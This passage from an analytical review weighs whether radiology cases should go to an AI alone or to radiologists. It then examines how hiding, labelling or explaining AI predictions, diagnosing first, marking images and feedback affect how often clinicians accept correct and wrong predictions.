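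This is good evidence that the radiologists added information, but it doesn't follow that they should decide these cases. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients were ill and 42 were healthy. The algorithms therefore missed nobody and raised 42 false alarms. The first radiologist missed 17 patients and raised 24 false alarms, one error fewer than the algorithms. But if a false alarm counts as half a missed diagnosis, the algorithms' errors were equivalent to 21 missed diagnoses and the first radiologist's to 29. The figures for the other two radiologists were 40 and 24.

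A formula that combined the radiologist's opinion with the algorithms' answer wouldn't change the decisions either. Of the 35 patients the first radiologist cleared, 17 (49%) were ill. That is well above the threshold of one third, so all 35 should still have a follow-up. The radiologist's opinion improves the estimated probability of disease, but at these costs a hospital would be paying for information it doesn't use.

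The radiologists in this test saw only the X-ray, and Alur and colleagues reasonably expect that they could add more with the clinical history. But the standard they were judged against also came from radiologists, which may favour their opinions. The results were similar for fluid around the lungs and for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). There were too few data to tell for an enlarged heart or for fluid in the lungs.

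*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) reports a related result from emergency care. Among patients with the same Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which doctors use to assess the risk from internal bleeding, doctors' decisions still predicted who would have a serious complication, even near the score at which guidelines recommend hospital admission. But the score is simple, and a better algorithm might capture some of what the doctors noticed.

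### Limits of the delegation result

The radiology analysis considers one condition at a time, which Agarwal and colleagues say suits cases in which the treating doctor has a particular condition in mind. Otherwise, a patient might need a radiologist for the heart even if the AI can decide about the lungs, and the hospital saves little by skipping half of a reading. If the rule sent 51% of patients to a radiologist for each condition, independently, 76% would need a radiologist when two conditions are assessed and 97% when five are. The conditions overlap, so the actual shares would be lower, but the saving of $4.90 would still shrink quickly. CheXpert also covers only a small part of what readers could report, so many findings would go unexamined if no radiologist opened the image.

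The AI was a 2019 academic model, although Agarwal and colleagues consider it similar to later commercial products. More cases should probably go to a better AI. In the fact-checking study, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and giving it web access raises the AI's own accuracy from 73.3% to 86.4%. The share of statements that people should decide falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and people's contribution to accuracy falls from 2.3 to 0.4 percentage points. This is a calculation from the 2024 curve, not a new experiment.

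Amin and colleagues' model supports the same conclusion. If people keep double-counting the evidence they share with an AI, a sufficiently good AI eventually does better alone than with a person, however much their evidence overlaps. The radiology result may therefore apply to only one stage of AI development, and a hospital would have to re-estimate the rule whenever it changed its AI.

The analysis also assumes that readers don't respond strategically. This matters most if a hospital asks radiologists for a probability and uses a formula to combine it with the AI's. A radiologist who believes 70% but expects the formula to lower the result could report 95%. There was little reason to take this risk in the fact-checking experiment, because a formula that used both opinions was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% under the best delegation rule. Radiologists may have more to contribute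 than the fact-checkers did, since they know the clinical history.

Hospitals may not be free to assign cases to the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools US regulators have approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than act independently.

In these calculations, a "missed diagnosis" is a disagreement with the panel, and nobody followed the patients to see whether it harmed them. The AI ranked lower against unaided readers when other readers set the standard, so using their standard might well send more cases to radiologists. Errors in the standard also matter more as AIs improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes by hand and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label. Basing a delegation rule on such labels could mean paying people to correct an AI that was already right.

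## Changing how the AI's prediction is presented

A hospital can keep showing radiologists the AI's predictions and try to help them use these better, instead of dividing cases between radiologists and the AI. Researchers have tried hiding some predictions, changing when readers see them, adding explanations and telling readers how well they did. Some of these changes raised accuracy, but no experiment has shown that any of them brings readers to the Bayesian benchmark. Most of the experiments couldn't have shown this, because they scored readers' yes-or-no answers or diagnoses instead of probabilities.

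| Change | Error it could correct | Who took part in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding uncertain predictions | Counting shared evidence twice, or taking weak evidence for strong | Hospital clinicians, not radiologists |
| Labelling predictions as reliable or uncertain | Too little weight on the reliable ones | Mammogram readers |
| Asking for the reader's own diagnosis first | Too much weight on the AI | Radiologists, veterinary radiologists, other medical staff |
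| Explaining the diagnosis in words | Too little weight on correct predictions | Radiologists, primary care doctors |
| Marking the image | Too little weight, ignored overlap | Radiologists, dermatologists, other doctors and trainees |
| Telling readers how they and the AI performed | Ill-calibrated confidence | Radiologists |

### Measuring acceptance of correct and wrong predictions

Readers can't see which of the AI's predictions are wrong. A change that simply makes the AI more persuasive will therefore lead them to accept more wrong predictions as well as more correct ones, so an experiment needs to measure both rates. The most direct way is to have readers answer, see the prediction and answer again. The cases that matter are those where the first answer and the prediction disagree. If the answers are yes or no, exactly one of the two is right, so:

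extra correct answers = (disagreements the AI had right × share accepted) − (disagreements the reader had right × share accepted)

"Share accepted" means how often the reader switched to the AI's answer.

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected the answers needed for this calculation. Eight practising radiologists looked for significant cancer in prostate MRI scans of 75 men, and their answers were checked against biopsies. They were right 63.2% of the time before seeing the AI's prediction and 66.2% afterwards, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time. On average, each radiologist disagreed with the AI on 22.6 scans and switched to its answer on 4.6 of them.

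If the radiologists changed their answers only when they disagreed with the AI, these figures imply that the AI was right in about 13.6 of the disagreements and the radiologists in 9.0. The radiologists accepted about 25% of the correct predictions, which gained them 3.4 answers, and about 13% of the wrong ones, which lost them 1.2. Accepting every prediction would have given them the AI's accuracy of 69.3%. Accepting half of the correct predictions and still only 13% of the wrong ones would have given them 70.7%.

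A change in presentation that leads radiologists to accept more of the AI's predictions, both correct and wrong, can still be worthwhile if the extra correct answers outnumber the extra mistakes. The ideal acceptance rate for wrong predictions is above zero, because even a perfect reasoner sometimes draws the wrong conclusion from misleading evidence.

When radiologists see the AI's prediction immediately, they give no first answer to compare with their final one. Researchers can still count how often final answers match the AI's correct and wrong predictions, but some of those answers would have matched without the AI. Researchers can estimate how many by including a group that doesn't see the predictions.

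### Hiding or labelling uncertain predictions

In the main experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% increased readers' errors. A program could hide these predictions and leave the decision to the reader. This resembles delegation, except that the reader may still see the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions and knows that the program has hidden one.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians who are told that a model is withholding its prediction decide as they would without an AI. For each of nine patients, 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. They had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, one group saw every prediction, while the other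 saw some predictions replaced by a message that the model "defers to you".

The table covers only the predictions that the program selected for hiding, about 89% of which were wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

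Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more than without any AI. They may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, although they had to tick a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests people can learn what the message means, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference statistically, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

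The experiment favored hiding predictions because the program used the correct diagnoses to choose which ones to hide, so it hid every wrong one. A real program would have to rely on the AI's uncertainty, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide some useful ones. On the other hand, the patients without AI always came first, so tiredness might explain part of the later errors.

Another option is to label each prediction with how far to trust it. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a conference study of mammograms in which the AI's predictions had three labels: reliable positive, reliable negative, and uncertain, which meant radiologists should use their own judgment. Sensitivity was 61.7% unaided, 73.3% with an ordinary AI and 95% with the labels. This large improvement may mean that labels help readers give reliable predictions more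 weight, but the study may have included very few cancers, since the three percentages match 37, 44 and 57 out of 60. It found no significant difference in specificity or AUC, though a considerable rise in false alarms could go undetected in a study that small.

### Diagnosing before or after seeing the AI

Asking radiologists to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's should prevent them from simply adopting it. It could also help them account for overlap between the AI's information and their own, since they can consider what the AI adds to what they concluded from the image. However, it may make them reluctant to change their recorded answer.

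In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters when radiologists see the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output at once, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who saw it at once reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 65% for the others. When the radiologists who had diagnosed first disagreed with the AI, they changed their answers only 5% of the time.

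Radiologists seem to have accepted both correct and incorrect AI predictions more often when they saw them before making a diagnosis. On the findings with the most reliable standard, radiologists who saw the AI's prediction first were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who diagnosed first. When the AI was wrong, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 66%. Because the AI was right on 94% of all findings, the two-point gain when it was right would outweigh the four-point loss when it was wrong. But these differences are about as large as chance could produce, and overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. Diagnosing first didn't make the radiologists noticeably slower either.

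The experiment also shows that a small detail of the display can affect how much weight radiologists give a prediction. The program showed a confidence score for every finding and added a red triangle when the score reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions from the start reported 20% of the findings with scores from 55% to 59%, but 48% of those with scores from 60% to 65%. Because the scores differ so little, the triangle probably caused most of the increase. Among radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the predictions, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%. A hospital that wants radiologists to respond to the strength of the evidence should be wary of adding a yes-or-no flag to a probability.

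Newer studies also find that people who diagnose first rarely change their minds. In Chen and colleagues' study, radiologists accepted 20% of the predictions they disagreed with. *Calibrating Reliance* reports tests with more than 300 medical professionals on knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and other material. The participants always made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, which improved their accuracy by only two percentage points. They ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and ignoring good advice did more harm.

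Researchers disagree about whether people should see the AI's output before or after making their own diagnosis. Cabitza (2023) found higher accuracy when the AI came first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment on skin disease in which people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming an opinion. The researchers suggest asking for an initial diagnosis first to prevent overreliance.

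These findings are compatible because making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction reduces reliance on the AI, which helps people who rely on it too much but hurts those who rely on it too little. Diagnosing first is therefore probably the wrong choice for radiologists who underweight an AI more accurate than they are, if accuracy is the only aim. But it gives the hospital the unaided readings needed to measure underweighting.

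### Explanations in words

An explanation might help radiologists tell correct predictions from wrong ones by letting them check the reasoning against the image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group worked unaided. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

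Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than unaided ones (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could easily be due to chance. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. It gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated correct explanations from incorrect ones.

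| What radiologists saw | Matched a correct diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

For the list, the table counts only matches with the top diagnosis. The list did badly on both measures. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages radiologists from thinking of others. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have avoided the usual trade-off, since radiologists accepted more correct diagnoses with it than with the diagnosis alone, and about as many wrong ones.

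This is the most encouraging result for practising radiologists, but the AI's diagnoses also differed between the groups. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One more correct case could add up to five percentage points, so better advice could explain much of the 7.2-point difference between these two groups. The wrong diagnoses were few and not all for the same patients, so it is hard to compare how often each group accepted them.

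When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasoning. Its advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. The published percentages imply that only eight cases remained. On those, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. The team points out that this check removes the cases in which the format mattered most. On all 20 cases, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

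A persuasive explanation can also lead readers to accept a wrong diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in *Radiology* (August 2026) led by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from a language model. In one case, the model argued convincingly for the wrong kind of tumour, and four of five readers accepted it. In another, the model argued well for the correct diagnosis, a fungal infection, and persuaded all three readers who had been wrong.

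Over all cases, readers given better explanations had 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion but 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong one. For a reader who would otherwise accept half of each, acceptance would rise to 56% for correct suggestions and 63% for wrong ones. Whether better explanations help therefore depends on how often the model is right. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The quality of the explanations varied with the case and the model, so some of these associations may reflect differences between the cases.

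Other doctors don't always benefit from explanations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) describes a skin disease experiment with 153 primary care doctors and 623 members of the public. According to HospiMedica, every type of explanation made the public more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. The doctors did best when they saw only the AI's prediction and confidence.

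### Marks on the image

An AI can also mark where on the image it has found something. This might correct underweighting, because a radiologist who had overlooked the spot can check it. The mark might also help radiologists judge whether the prediction overlaps with what they have already seen. The prediction probably adds little if the AI marks a shadow the radiologist has already considered, but it is more likely to be new evidence if the mark is somewhere else.

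In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked radiologists, other doctors and trainees to look for bleeding in 50 brain CT scans. Participants read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with both the prediction and marks on the scan. The marks made participants less likely to reject correct predictions and improved their performance, especially on difficult cases with bleeding.

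*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives figures from the version in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised readers, and the AI was right on 80% of the scans. Compared with no AI, correct predictions with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). This would raise the accuracy of a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided to 88%. The odds ratio combines the effects of the prediction and the marks. It covers only correct predictions, so it can't show whether the marks made people more likely to accept wrong ones.

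Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct predictions did more harm than accepting wrong ones. This depends partly on how many of the predictions are correct. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, rejecting 10% of the correct ones leads to four mistakes, as many as accepting 40% of the wrong ones. With a less accurate AI, accepting wrong predictions could do more harm.

An earlier experiment gives less reason to expect large gains for specialists. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal and emergency medicine. The non-radiologists benefited from correct advice with an explanation, but the radiologists already got most cases right and had little room to improve. The analysis covered only six X-rays, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

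Results were better among dermatologists than among Xu and colleagues' primary care doctors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013), and the more experienced ones gained about as much as the others.

### Feedback and training

Radiologists who learn that the AI is more accurate than they are have a reason to give its predictions more weight. At least a month after their first experiment, Chen and colleagues showed each of the eight radiologists a summary of their own results. It listed the radiologist's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity before and after seeing the AI's predictions, along with the same figures for the AI alone. It also showed how often the radiologist had switched to the AI's answer and how many of those changes had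 been right. The radiologists had to answer a question about the figures before they went on to read 100 scans, this time seeing the AI's prediction from the start.

The radiologists had already read fifty of these scans in the first experiment, where their accuracy on them was 62.5% unaided and 65.7% with the AI. After the feedback, their accuracy with the AI on the same fifty scans was 64.7%. The AI alone was right on 70.0%. Giving feedback and showing the prediction earlier therefore produced no detectable improvement in accuracy, although eight radiologists are too few to rule out a modest one. The team made both changes together, so one could also have helped while the other did harm.

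We can estimate both acceptance rates from the published figures for all the scans. In the first experiment, the radiologists' final answers matched about 80% of the AI's correct predictions and 65% of its wrong ones. In the second, they matched about 82% and 68%. Both rates rose slightly, as they would if radiologists trusted the AI a little more without getting better at recognising its mistakes. But half of the scans were new, which could also explain such small differences.

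A summary shows radiologists how good the AI is overall, but not when to believe it. Feedback after each case could teach them which predictions tend to be wrong, but none of these experiments tested it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a team's recommendations in *European Radiology*, including training on common AI failures and lessons built around cases where the reader and the AI disagreed. These proposals are sensible, but they still need a trial that measures both acceptance rates.

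Agarwal and colleagues also suggest learning and further training, because they calculate large gains for radiologists who combine the evidence correctly. The training would have to cover the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own, as well as the weight given to the AI. Radiologists would also have to learn how often disease is present at each displayed percentage, or the hospital could correct the percentages before displaying them.

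A program could also combine the radiologist's estimate with the AI's prediction. The radiologist would enter their estimate, and the program would show how often disease was present in past patients with a similar estimate and a similar AI prediction. A radiologist who entered 20% might see a combined figure of 33%, which already accounts for the overlap between the two. This is the calculation behind the Bayesian benchmark, so it needs many past patients with known diagnoses. The radiologist would still decide whether to accept the combined figure, and none of these experiments tested whether they would.
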